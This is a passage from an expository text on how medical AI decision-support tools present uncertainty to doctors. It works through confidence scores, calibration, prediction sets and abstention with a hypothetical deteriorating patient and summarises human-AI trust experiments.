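A recorded outcome may also be someone's earlier judgement. If doctors tended to miss heart failure in women, the retrieved records will list some women with heart failure under another diagnosis. A model trained on the same records may have learned the same error, and the software would then count its wrong predictions as right. The doctor would see a high local accuracy for the patients the hospital had been misdiagnosing.

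Retrieval also uses one patient's record to help treat another. The patients in the SupportPrim PT collection gave written consent, and the researchers removed identifying details. In a small hospital, that may not be enough, because staff could recognise a former patient from their age, a rare disease and the month of admission. The software could show age bands instead of exact ages, or only the totals, such as four out of ten. But the less the doctor can see of the ten patients, the harder it is to judge whether they resemble the one in front of her.

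## Confidence scores and stated accuracy

Past cases take time to read. A confidence score is a single number, and most prediction models already produce one. The invented patient's 72% starts as a raw score, or logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The model converts the logit z into a probability with the sigmoid function:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives 50%, this patient's logit of 0.94 gives 72%, and a logit of 3 gives 95%. A model that chooses among several diagnoses has a logit for each. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The largest one is the confidence score. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, averages the trees' probabilities instead. (When a language model states its confidence in words, the statement is part of the generated text and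 may not match any of these calculations.)

Some displays use "confidence" for a different number. In Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély's *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in knee X-rays with an AI's help. The "confidence" on their screens was |2p − 1|, which is 0% when the model is evenly split and 100% when it is certain. On that scale, the invented patient's 72% would appear as 44%. A doctor who read 44% as the chance that the prediction was right would conclude that it was probably wrong.

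### Noise and lack of knowledge

A predicted risk of deterioration can be near 50% for two different reasons. The hospital may have treated a thousand patients with the same readings, half of whom deteriorated. The outcome then depends on chance or on things the record doesn't contain, and another thousand patients would not change the figure. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Alternatively, the patient may have a rare blood disease that the hospital has never treated, and the 50% is little more than a guess. This is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data would reduce.

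Two patients can have the same 50% confidence score, one because of noise and the other because the model lacks knowledge. The doctor can't tell from the score which reason applies, but her response should depend on it. She can trust the 50% and watch the patient closely if the cause is noise, but should set the figure aside and use her own judgement if the model lacks knowledge.

Some methods try to measure uncertainty from lack of knowledge separately from uncertainty due to noise. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) mentions training several networks and comparing their predictions. If five networks all give a patient a probability between 48% and 52%, the uncertainty probably comes from noise, but if their predictions range from 10% to 90%, the data were insufficient to determine the probability. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement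 because networks trained on the same records can make the same mistake.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In symbols:

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p

For a yes-or-no prediction, it is easier to group patients by predicted risk. Very few past patients will have had a risk of exactly 72%, so the hospital has to use ranges. Suppose it checks the model on 2,000 past patients:

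| Predicted risk | Patients | Average prediction | Deteriorated | Observed rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 1,560 | 3.4% | 100 | 6.4% | 3 |
| 50–65% | 40 | 58% | 20 | 50% | 8 |
| 65–80% | 200 | 72% | 110 | 55% | 17 |
| Above 80% | 200 | 90% | 170 | 85% | 5 |

Of the 200 patients in the hypothetical patient's range, 110 deteriorated, so the patient's risk appears closer to 55% than 72%. If the ward reserves its last intensive-care bed for patients whose risk is above 60%, this patient would no longer qualify.

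The 55% is an estimate from 200 patients, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 62%. The hospital can therefore be confident that 72% is too high, but less confident that the risk is below 60%. The check also differs from a measure of local accuracy, because these patients share a score but may have little else in common.

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate in each range against the average prediction. With perfect calibration, all the points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for the 65–80% range lies well below it. This problem does not show in the model's overall figures. The model still sorts 88% of the 2,000 patients correctly, and its average prediction of 20% matches the ward's actual rate.

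Expected calibration error (ECE) sums up the diagram in one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each range:

ECE = Σ over ranges of (patients in range ÷ all patients) × |observed rate − average prediction|

The expected calibration error for this model is 0.78 × 3 + 0.02 × 8 + 0.10 × 17 + 0.10 × 5 = 4.7 percentage points. It is small because most patients are at low risk and their scores are nearly right. It also depends on the choice of ranges, and would be zero if the hospital put all 2,000 patients in one range. Guo and colleagues suggest that high-risk applications may also need the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any range. Here that gap is 17 points, and it occurs among the patients for whom the bed is in question.

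### Why scores are too high, and how to correct them

Guo and colleagues found that networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated. On a standard set of images with 100 categories, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.9%, compared with 16.5% for a much more accurate one with 110 layers. They attribute this to training, which penalises a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by raising its confidence in each from 90% to 99%, which makes it overconfident on new cases.

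This is not true of every modern network. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared later designs in 2021, and *VOLTA* (2026) summarises work from that year as showing that some of them, including Vision Transformers, are both highly accurate and well calibrated. Because calibration differs between models, a hospital has to check the one it is using.

The correction that worked best for Guo and colleagues is temperature scaling. Developers divide every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before converting it into a probability:

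p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z ÷ T))

The temperature, T, is the value that best fits the outcomes of a separate set of past cases. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 50% but never across it, so the yes-or-no predictions and the accuracy stay the same. Adjusting this single number cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Temperature scaling would not correct the decision about the bed. The best temperature for the 2,000 past patients is about 1.3, which lowers this patient's predicted risk from 72% to 67%, still above 60%. A single temperature cannot correct a model whose scores are slightly too extreme in most ranges and far too high in one. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed rate in its range, would give 55%. But it needs many patients in every range, and it generally did worse than temperature scaling on Guo and colleagues' image tasks.

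### Which predictions to doubt

The confidence score is meant to help the user decide which individual predictions to doubt. If the scores are calibrated, 45 of every 100 patients flagged at 55% confidence will stay stable, compared with 15 of every 100 flagged at 85%. A doctor with time to re-examine a few patients should start with those at 55%.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 23 healthcare professionals about AI decision-support tools. Twenty-two wanted to know how uncertain a recommendation was, and 20 wanted to know which features had contributed to it.

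But low confidence alone isn't a reason to reverse a prediction. A yes-or-no model predicts whichever outcome it rates as more likely, so its confidence is always at least 50%. If it is calibrated, even its least confident predictions are right at least half the time. To gain from overriding one, the doctor needs evidence that the model lacks, such as the patient's recent seizure. The score helps her decide which cases to check for such evidence.

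Calibration alone also doesn't make a score useful. If the average risk on a ward were 20%, a model that gave every patient a 20% risk would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help the doctor decide whom to check first.

### Unfamiliar patients, new hospitals and subgroups

A model can give a high score to an input unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a nurse types the invented patient's lactate as 42 instead of 4.2. No patient in the records had such a value, so the model has to extrapolate. If its logit rises steadily with lactate, the logit will be very large, and the sigmoid will convert it to a predicted risk close to 100%.

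One remedy is to show both the prediction and how familiar the case is. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), participants saw a melanoma score for each skin lesion and a "reliability score", which measured how consistently the network processed the image compared with its nearest training images. One lesion had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of 11, a warning that would have been missed by anyone who saw only the melanoma score. Because all the participants saw both scores, the study doesn't show whether the reliability score helped.

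Moving a model to another hospital can spoil its calibration even if every patient looks familiar. Guo and colleagues' methods assume that new cases come from the same population as the cases used for the correction. Suppose the 72% were perfectly calibrated on a ward where 20% of patients deteriorate, and the hospital then used the model on a ward where only 10% do. If deteriorating patients have the same kinds of readings on both wards, and so do stable ones, the odds change in proportion to the odds of deterioration on each ward:

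new odds = (72 ÷ 28) × (10 ÷ 90) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) = 1.14

Odds of 1.14 correspond to a risk of 53%. Somebody can recalculate the risk this way only if they notice that the rate has changed. Differences in treatment or measurement would require a new check against outcomes.

A score that is well calibrated on average can also be badly wrong for a subgroup. Suppose the hospital corrects the 72% to 55%, then looks again at the 200 patients behind that figure. Forty had chronic lung disease, which can make people breathe fast all the time, and only 10 of them (25%) deteriorated. Of the other 160, 100 (62.5%) did. The corrected score is therefore far too high for patients with chronic lung disease and too low for the rest. If the invented patient does not have chronic lung disease, the risk is back above the 60% threshold.

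A hospital can check any group it thinks of, but the rates for small groups are imprecise. Any errors in the records also affect the check, as they do local accuracy. In Baltay and colleagues' study, a radiologist and two trainees regraded the 50 knee X-rays. Of the 25 images labelled healthy, they judged five to show arthritis and 14 to be indeterminate. The three readers also often disagreed with one another.

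### Better-placed trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people use well-calibrated confidence scores as intended. They had 72 online participants judge whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the model's. Half the participants saw a confidence score that told them how often the model was right about similar people, such as "correct 8 times out of 10". The cases came in equal numbers from five levels of confidence between 50% and 100%.

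When participants saw the confidence score, they switched to the model's prediction much more often if confidence was above 80%, whereas without it they switched about equally often at every confidence level. The score had this effect even in a version where participants could use the model only by handing over the decision without seeing its prediction. It led them to trust the more reliable predictions more, but did not significantly improve their final accuracy.

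Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the same cases were hard for people and the model. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. Participants therefore had nothing better to replace its low-confidence predictions with, and they usually agreed with its high-confidence ones already. Some participants were also told the person's marital status, which the model wasn't given, but this made no significant difference. Leaving it out made the model only one percentage point less accurate, so knowing it can't have been much of an advantage. A doctor who can examine the patient may have a much larger advantage over a model.

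In a second experiment, another nine participants saw SHAP scores instead. They did not switch more often when the model was more confident, and their accuracy did not improve. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

Other results are mixed. Behzad and colleagues found that people made better decisions with a confidence score on a similar income task, but the score also made them more likely to follow the AI when it was confident and wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer.

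The format of confidence scores can also matter. In Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt's *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (2026), 104 participants matched customers' emails to standard replies that an AI had ranked. Some saw the AI's confidence in each reply as a decimal number, and others saw it as a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked a wrong reply first and the right one second. In one case, the wrong reply scored 0.50 (yellow) and the right one 0.24 (red). Fifty-one of 53 participants with numbers found the right reply, compared with 43 of 51 with lights. In the other case, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. This time, 35 of 53 participants with numbers found the right reply, compared with 45 of 51 with lights. The red light seems to have put people off the right reply, while the two yellow lights seem to have made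 them choose for themselves. With only two such emails, however, other differences between the emails could also explain the results.

### Overconfident and underconfident models

Zhang and colleagues had checked that their scores were accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately used scores that weren't. Their 126 participants guessed which of three cities a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence differed between groups:

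| | Average confidence 60% | Average confidence 70% | Average confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often participants adopted the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| Participants who noticed the scores were off | 29% | | 26% |

Scores that were too high made participants adopt more wrong suggestions, and scores that were too low made them reject more right ones. Either way, participants lost almost half of the benefit. Most thought the scores were about right, and they had little chance to find out otherwise because nobody told them which answers were correct.

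In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback after every practice photo. About three-quarters of the participants with miscalibrated scores now recognised the problem. Those with the overconfident AI followed fewer wrong suggestions, but they also came to doubt its accuracy and rejected more correct ones, so their results did not improve significantly. It seems better to correct the scores before showing them, because users who are warned that scores run ten points too high have to subtract ten in every case.

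Feedback can also damage trust for a long time. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw 60 invented questions with an AI's answers and confidence scores. They bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right and then learned the result. For one group, the AI gave five wrong answers in a row with 70–100% confidence, starting at question 11. This group bet 5 cents on average and judged the answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that never saw such errors. Five right answers with very low confidence did less damage.

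Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. A single error had no clear effect on participants' bets. After nine errors, participants judged 72% of the next answers correctly, compared with 92% in the comparison group. Their accuracy had recovered to 84% by the last 20 questions, but they were still betting less.

The experiment probably exaggerates what users lose by distrusting a confidence score. Apart from the planted errors, every answer with a confidence above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. The scores were therefore not calibrated in the usual sense, which would require 40% of the answers at 60% confidence to be wrong. They were an almost perfect guide, and the participants had no other information to go on. A doctor who stopped trusting an ordinary confidence score would lose less, and could still examine the patient.

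If users habitually give a model too little weight, deliberately exaggerating its confidence scores could push them towards the right amount. Dhuliawala and colleagues cite an experiment in which Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) adjusted a model's reported confidence to suit human behaviour and concluded that uncalibrated scores improved joint results. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that the experiment did not examine how trust changes over time. A doctor who discovered the exaggeration might discount every later score.

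### Confident accusations

People may also resist a confident prediction because of what acting on it would mean. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 participants to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were true. A fictitious AI rated each account on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants answered on the same scale. The AI's stated accuracy was either 54% or 89%.

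When the AI classified a statement as a lie, participants' ratings were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's, but when it classified a statement as true, their ratings were only 5 points closer to "lie". The more confident the AI was that someone had lied, the further participants' ratings were from its own. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to accuse anyone. Participants also tended to overestimate their own ability to detect lies.

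The title overstates the finding a little. A participant who moves the AI's −45 to −20 has deviated by 25 points but still thinks the account is a lie. People who avoid the ends of a scale will also deviate more from extreme ratings, whatever the subject. But this habit can't be the whole explanation, because deviations did not grow significantly with confidence when the AI said "true".

The resistance lowered participants' performance when the AI was accurate. Loconte and colleagues measured how well ratings separated true accounts from lies, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, and participants using it scored 0.76. With the weak AI, participants scored 0.57 and the AI scored 0.54, which was not a significant difference.

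### Aligning the score with the user's own confidence

A calibrated risk score may still mislead a doctor who combines it with her own impression of the patient. Suppose she is worried about some patients with a predicted risk of 40% and some with a predicted risk of 55%. Among the patients who worry her, 60% of those with the lower score deteriorate, but only 50% of those with the higher score do. Both scores can still be calibrated across all patients if those who don't worry her deteriorate less than 40% of the time at the lower score and more than 55% of the time at the higher one. If she has one free bed and gives it to the worrying patient with the higher score, she chooses the patient who is less likely to deteriorate.

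*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, proposes scores that avoid such reversals. Roughly, if either the doctor's confidence or the model's rises and the other does not fall, the true risk should not fall. They prove that calibrating the scores separately at each level of the doctor's own confidence is enough. This is a form of multicalibration, which means calibration within many groups at once. The hospital would check the 55% score separately for patients who worry the doctor and for those who don't.

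*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea with 703 people playing an online card game. Closer alignment between the AI's confidence scores and players' own confidence was associated with better decisions, and adjusting the scores to match players' confidence improved both alignment and decisions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment can also make it more efficient to learn how best to combine the person's judgement with the AI's. On a ward, however, the adjustment would require doctors to record their own estimates for hundreds of patients, and doctors may mean different things when they say they are worried.

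Users' confidence also changes when they see the model's. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's. This improved some participants' self-assessment, but others became more confident than their accuracy justified and then adopted fewer of the AI's correct predictions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. A hospital that wants a doctor's independent estimate therefore has to ask for it before showing her the AI's confidence score.

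### Stated accuracy and stated limitations

Some systems describe the model as a whole, most simply with an accuracy figure. A single figure can mislead even when it is correct. The invented model is right for 88% of patients, but its accuracy differs greatly between its two predictions. Of the 1,560 past patients it predicted would stay stable, 94% did. Of the 440 it predicted would deteriorate, only 68% did, which is the figure a doctor needs when looking at a warning.

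Telling people how accurate a model is can make them follow it more without making them more selective about which predictions they follow. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, participants who were told that the AI was 80% accurate had 31% higher odds of following it than those who saw only its predictions. The increase was about the same for right and wrong predictions, but it was not statistically significant for the wrong ones. The accuracy figure barely improved participants' scores, although Behzad and colleagues write that any information about the AI's performance helped.

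A high stated accuracy also does not ensure that people follow a model when they should. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. On a difficult task, they were right 37.0% of the time on their own and only 49.8% of the time when they saw the AI's answers. If the AI was as accurate as stated, they would have done far better by always agreeing with it.

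A list of a model's strengths and limitations could be more useful, because it can describe when the model fails. Ventura and colleagues tested several introductions to their skin-lesion system on 418 people in the UK. One group saw no example predictions, while others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or both. A final group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction. All participants then rated their trust in 15 predictions and estimated how accurate the predictions were.

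The warning had a small effect on these ratings compared with seeing no examples. It had no effect on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers accounted for differences between participants. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. Participants' judgments also didn't improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were right.

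Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far participants' trust ratings were from the system's actual performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. But much of that 31% may be due to differences in the system's accuracy between the sets, since people who gave every set the same rating would still have been further off on some than on others. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

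The warning about rotated and blurred photos also gave participants no way to tell which of the 15 predictions it applied to. In Wysocki and colleagues' study, clinicians could check the tool's limitation against the patient. The tool recommended whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19, but it considered only the severity of the COVID-19. Two of the ten invented patients needed admission because of their recent chemotherapy, and the tool recommended sending them home. With a line such as "does not consider complications of chemotherapy", clinicians would have known which recommendations to question, but the study didn't test one. It tested a display of contributing features and of past patients' scores and outcomes, including the tool's errors, and found that the display did little to help clinicians understand the tool's limitations.

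## Prediction sets, ranges and abstention

A confidence score can mislead when the model is badly calibrated. A prediction set is a list of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the true one at a chosen rate, whether or not the model is well calibrated. The rate at which the sets actually do so is called their coverage. For a chest X-ray, the set might be "pneumonia or heart failure", and a longer list means more uncertainty. The most common way to build prediction sets is split conformal prediction.

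### From nine past patients to a set

The "split" is between the past cases that train the model and others that the developers hold out. Suppose the hospital held out nine patients. The software runs the model on each of them and calculates an error score:

error score = 1 − the probability the model gave to what actually happened

One of the nine had a predicted risk of 70% and deteriorated, which gives an error score of 0.30. Another had a predicted risk of 85% but stayed stable, which gives a score of 0.85. From lowest to highest, the nine scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.60 and 0.85.

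The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1) × c⌉

Here n is the number of held-out cases, c is the coverage the designer wants, and the brackets mean rounding up. For 80% coverage, k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.60.

The software then gives each possible outcome for the new patient the error score it would have if it came true. With a predicted risk of 72%, "deteriorates" scores 0.28 and "stays stable" scores 0.72. The set contains every outcome that scores no higher than the threshold:

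| Chosen coverage | Threshold | Set for the invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | Empty |
| 80% | 0.60 | "Deteriorates" |
| 90% | 0.85 | "Deteriorates" or "stays stable" |
| 95% | None | "Deteriorates" or "stays stable" |

At 95%, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the software has to list everything. The same happens at any coverage above 90%.

The designer's choice of coverage changes the message. For the same patient and model, the doctor sees a clear warning at 80% coverage and a list that rules nothing out at 90%. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) suggests that doctors could set the level themselves. The display has to at least show which level was used.

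The guarantee assumes that the new patient and the nine held-out patients are exchangeable, meaning that the ten were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's error score is then equally likely to take any rank among the ten, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the set contains the true outcome. This holds even for a poor model, although its sets will be larger. The guarantee no longer applies if the hospital moves the model to another ward or changes how it treats these patients.

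For a yes-or-no prediction, a set contains less information than the risk figure. With these nine scores and 90% coverage, patients below 15% risk get "stays stable", those above 85% get "deteriorates", and everyone in between gets both, so a doctor couldn't tell a patient at 20% from one at 80% from the set alone. Sets make more sense when there are many possible answers, as with a rash that could be any of 30 diseases.

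### Coverage is an average

Coverage is an average over many cases, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, and the chance that a set is right for one patient can be quite different. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* instead explains a 95% set of two diseases as meaning that the patient has one or the other "with 95% probability". The invented patient's 80% set contains only "deteriorates", but if the 72% probability is well calibrated, that set is right for only 72 of every 100 such patients. Coverage can still reach 80% overall because other patients' sets are right more often, including sets that list both outcomes, which are always right.

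The guarantee is also an average over the different sets of patients a hospital could have held out. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested this on images of colon tissue, with a target of 90% coverage. They drew many separate groups of ten held-out images and calculated a threshold from each. Average coverage was above 90%, as the theory predicts, but 19% of the thresholds had coverage below 85%. With groups of 200, this shortfall disappeared.

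A hospital normally sets its threshold once and uses it for months, so its coverage depends on the one group of held-out patients used to set it. With nine held-out patients and a 90% target, the probability that true coverage is below 85% is about 23% (0.85⁹). This example uses nine patients to show the arithmetic, and a real ward would need far more.

Coverage can also differ greatly between groups of patients. Suppose the sets contain the true outcome for 95% of patients under 75 and 70% of older ones. If a fifth of patients are 75 or over, overall coverage is 90%, and the shortfall in older patients is easy to miss. The standard remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each group from its own held-out cases. According to *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026), Lu and colleagues did this for skin images and maintained coverage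 across demographic groups. The paper adds that conformal methods have rarely been used so far in clinical risk models based on case records.

Small groups give imprecise results, as they do in calibration checks. A patient can also belong to several groups, such as women, people over 75 and people with lung disease. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the chosen coverage for every individual patient unless it gives lists too long to be useful.

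Equal coverage across groups, which some researchers have proposed as a standard of fairness, does not ensure equally good decisions. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* reports experiments in which giving people prediction sets led to unequal results between groups. One plausible reason is that the groups a model handles worst need larger sets to reach the same coverage, and people choose less accurately from larger sets.

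### Ranges for quantities

When the model predicts a quantity, such as length of stay, a prediction interval takes the place of a set. The error score is usually the distance between the predicted and actual values. Suppose the model predicts a 6-day stay for the invented patient, and its errors for nine held-out patients were 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 4 and 9 days. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the eighth error, 4 days, so the interval runs from 2 to 10 days. For 90%, it is the ninth error, 9 days, so the interval runs from 0 to 15 days.

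The second interval is almost useless for planning beds because one patient stayed much longer than predicted. This simple method also gives every patient the same margin, whether they are recovering from a routine hip operation or from sepsis. A common improvement is to divide each error by the expected error for that kind of patient, then multiply the resulting margin by the expected error for the new patient. This makes intervals narrower for patients whose stays are easier to predict and wider for others.

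As with prediction sets, the 80% coverage rate is an average over patients. An interval of 2 to 10 days also doesn't show whether 3 days is as likely as 6, which a manager with one free bed might want to know.

### Experiments with sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 members of the public. Each did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. A third of participants had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and told participants what the coverage was.

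On all three tasks, participants given conformal sets were significantly more accurate than those given three answers. They were also significantly more accurate than those given no help. On the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for participants given three answers. They weren't consistently faster.

The conformal lists had the advantage of being shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers. They helped most when they contained just one answer, which is the same as an ordinary prediction. The trial had no group that saw only the model's top answer, so it can't show that sets are better than a single prediction with a confidence score. The model alone was right 67.2% of the time on emotions, well above any group of participants, and it was also more accurate than they were at classifying names. People with sets were more accurate than the model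 only on the flashed photographs.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues had 600 people label images from 1,000 categories. Participants worked either unaided or with the model's top prediction, its top ten predictions, or a conformal set. Only the top-one and top-ten predictions came with confidence scores. Some images were ordinary photographs, and the researchers heavily corrupted others with blur, snow or frost to make them unlike the held-out images used to calibrate the sets. They also sorted the images by how hard they were for the model.

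| Images | Average length of set | Accuracy with top prediction | With top ten | With set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Prediction sets did worst on the easy corrupted images, where the top prediction was always right and extra answers could only distract. They did better on the hard ones, mainly because they still contained the right answer for nine in ten images. On these images, the top prediction was almost never right, and the top ten predictions contained the right answer for 60% of one group and 20% of the other.

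The guarantee does not cover corrupted images, but coverage stayed high on them because the sets grew very long. On the images with the longest sets, people without help were right 52.2% of the time, slightly more often than people who had a list of 91 answers to search. The researchers suggest it might be better to withhold predictions for such images.

People can also choose the wrong answer when the prediction set contains the right one. When participants with sets mislabelled an ordinary image, the right label was in the set 60% of the time.

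### Making people choose from the set

If people often reject a right answer in the prediction set, a designer could require them to choose from the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this on 2,751 people, who sorted images into 16 categories. In the strict version, participants had to pick from the set. In the lenient version, they could also choose "Other" and give a different answer. The strict version produced higher accuracy at every competitive level of coverage.

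*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) reports that people who were free to choose answers outside the prediction set sometimes found the right answer when the set had missed it, but more often gave a wrong answer when the right one was in the set.

Under the strict version, people always answer wrongly when the set misses the true answer. Lower coverage makes such misses more common, but it also shrinks the sets, which makes the choice easier. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore search for the coverage at which real people score highest. To speed up the search, they assume that someone who picks the right answer from a large set would also have picked it from any smaller set that contained it. They can then use each response to learn about many levels of coverage at once.

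These results don't justify restricting doctors' choices. The participants saw the same image as the model and had no other information, whereas a doctor may know about a seizure that isn't in the record. A strict display at 80% coverage would leave the invented patient's doctor with one option, "deteriorates". She could not override the model but would still be accountable for the result.

### What should a user do with a set?

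If a doctor has a calibrated probability and can say how bad each kind of mistake would be, she can work out which action does the least harm on average. Hullman and colleagues argue that the best use of a prediction set is underdefined, because coverage has no such clear connection to a decision. One doctor might pick the answer in the set that best fits her own impression, another might prepare for the most dangerous answer, and a third might order more tests because the set is large. All three are sensible, and the coverage guarantee gives no reason to prefer one.

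Other researchers have proposed rules that do define a best use. Kiyani and colleagues (2025) recommend the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. They prove that this is optimal for a cautious person who wants the best result that can be assured at the chosen rate, say in 90% of cases. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that the rule ignores outcomes outside the set, however catastrophic. Their own rule chooses the action with the lowest value of

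worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

where α is the share of cases the sets may miss, and the second term counts only if it is positive.

Another invented patient has a predicted risk of 5% and a 90% set of "stays stable". Routine care causes no harm if the patient stays stable and 100 points of harm if the patient deteriorates unnoticed. Hourly checks cause 5 points of harm if the patient stays stable and 15 if not. Kiyani and colleagues' rule recommends routine care, because it causes less harm than hourly checks if the patient stays stable (0 points versus 5). Wang and Dobriban's rule scores routine care at 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10 points and hourly checks at 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6, so it recommends the checks.

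But if the 5% is well calibrated, routine care has an expected loss of 5 points and hourly checks 5.5, so routine care is slightly better. Wang and Dobriban's rule has to allow for a 10% chance of deterioration because it uses only the set. Replacing a reliable probability with a set discards useful information. Their rule is more attractive when nobody trusts the probabilities.

The rule's derivation also assumes that coverage holds for each patient separately, which is generally impossible to guarantee. Wang and Dobriban apply the rule with coverage that holds only on average across patients, and report fewer critical mistakes than with competing rules on tasks that included medical diagnosis. The decision can also affect the outcome. If the doctor moves the patient to intensive care, the set should cover what will happen there, not on the ward. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*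 (2026) extends the approach to such cases.

These rules address part of Hullman and colleagues' objection. They identify the best action for someone who has only a prediction set and a table of harms. A doctor can also see the patient, and neither rule uses what she observes.

### Abstention and deferral

A prediction set that lists every outcome is close to abstention, where the model withholds its prediction. The simplest system shows a prediction only if its confidence score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold removes errors but leaves more cases to the user.

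The hospital's check on 2,000 past patients shows the trade. For simplicity, assume that all 1,560 predictions of "will stay stable" had confidence above 80%:

| Confidence required | Predictions shown | Wrong predictions shown | Error rate | Cases left to the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 240 | 12.0% | 0 |
| 65% | 1,960 | 220 | 11.2% | 40 |
| 80% | 1,760 | 130 | 7.4% | 240 |

The 80% threshold nearly halves the number of wrong predictions the doctor sees. But it hides 240 predictions, including the 72% prediction for the invented patient, and 130 of those were right. Hiding them helps only if the doctor decides more than 130 of those cases correctly by herself, which she may not do if the same patients are hard for both her and the model.

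Deferral methods are meant to account for this by estimating how well the person would do. Cresswell and colleagues describe one by Babbar and colleagues, which adapts to a particular expert and hands over the cases that expert is more likely to get right. To use it on a ward, the hospital would need many examples of the doctor's unaided decisions.

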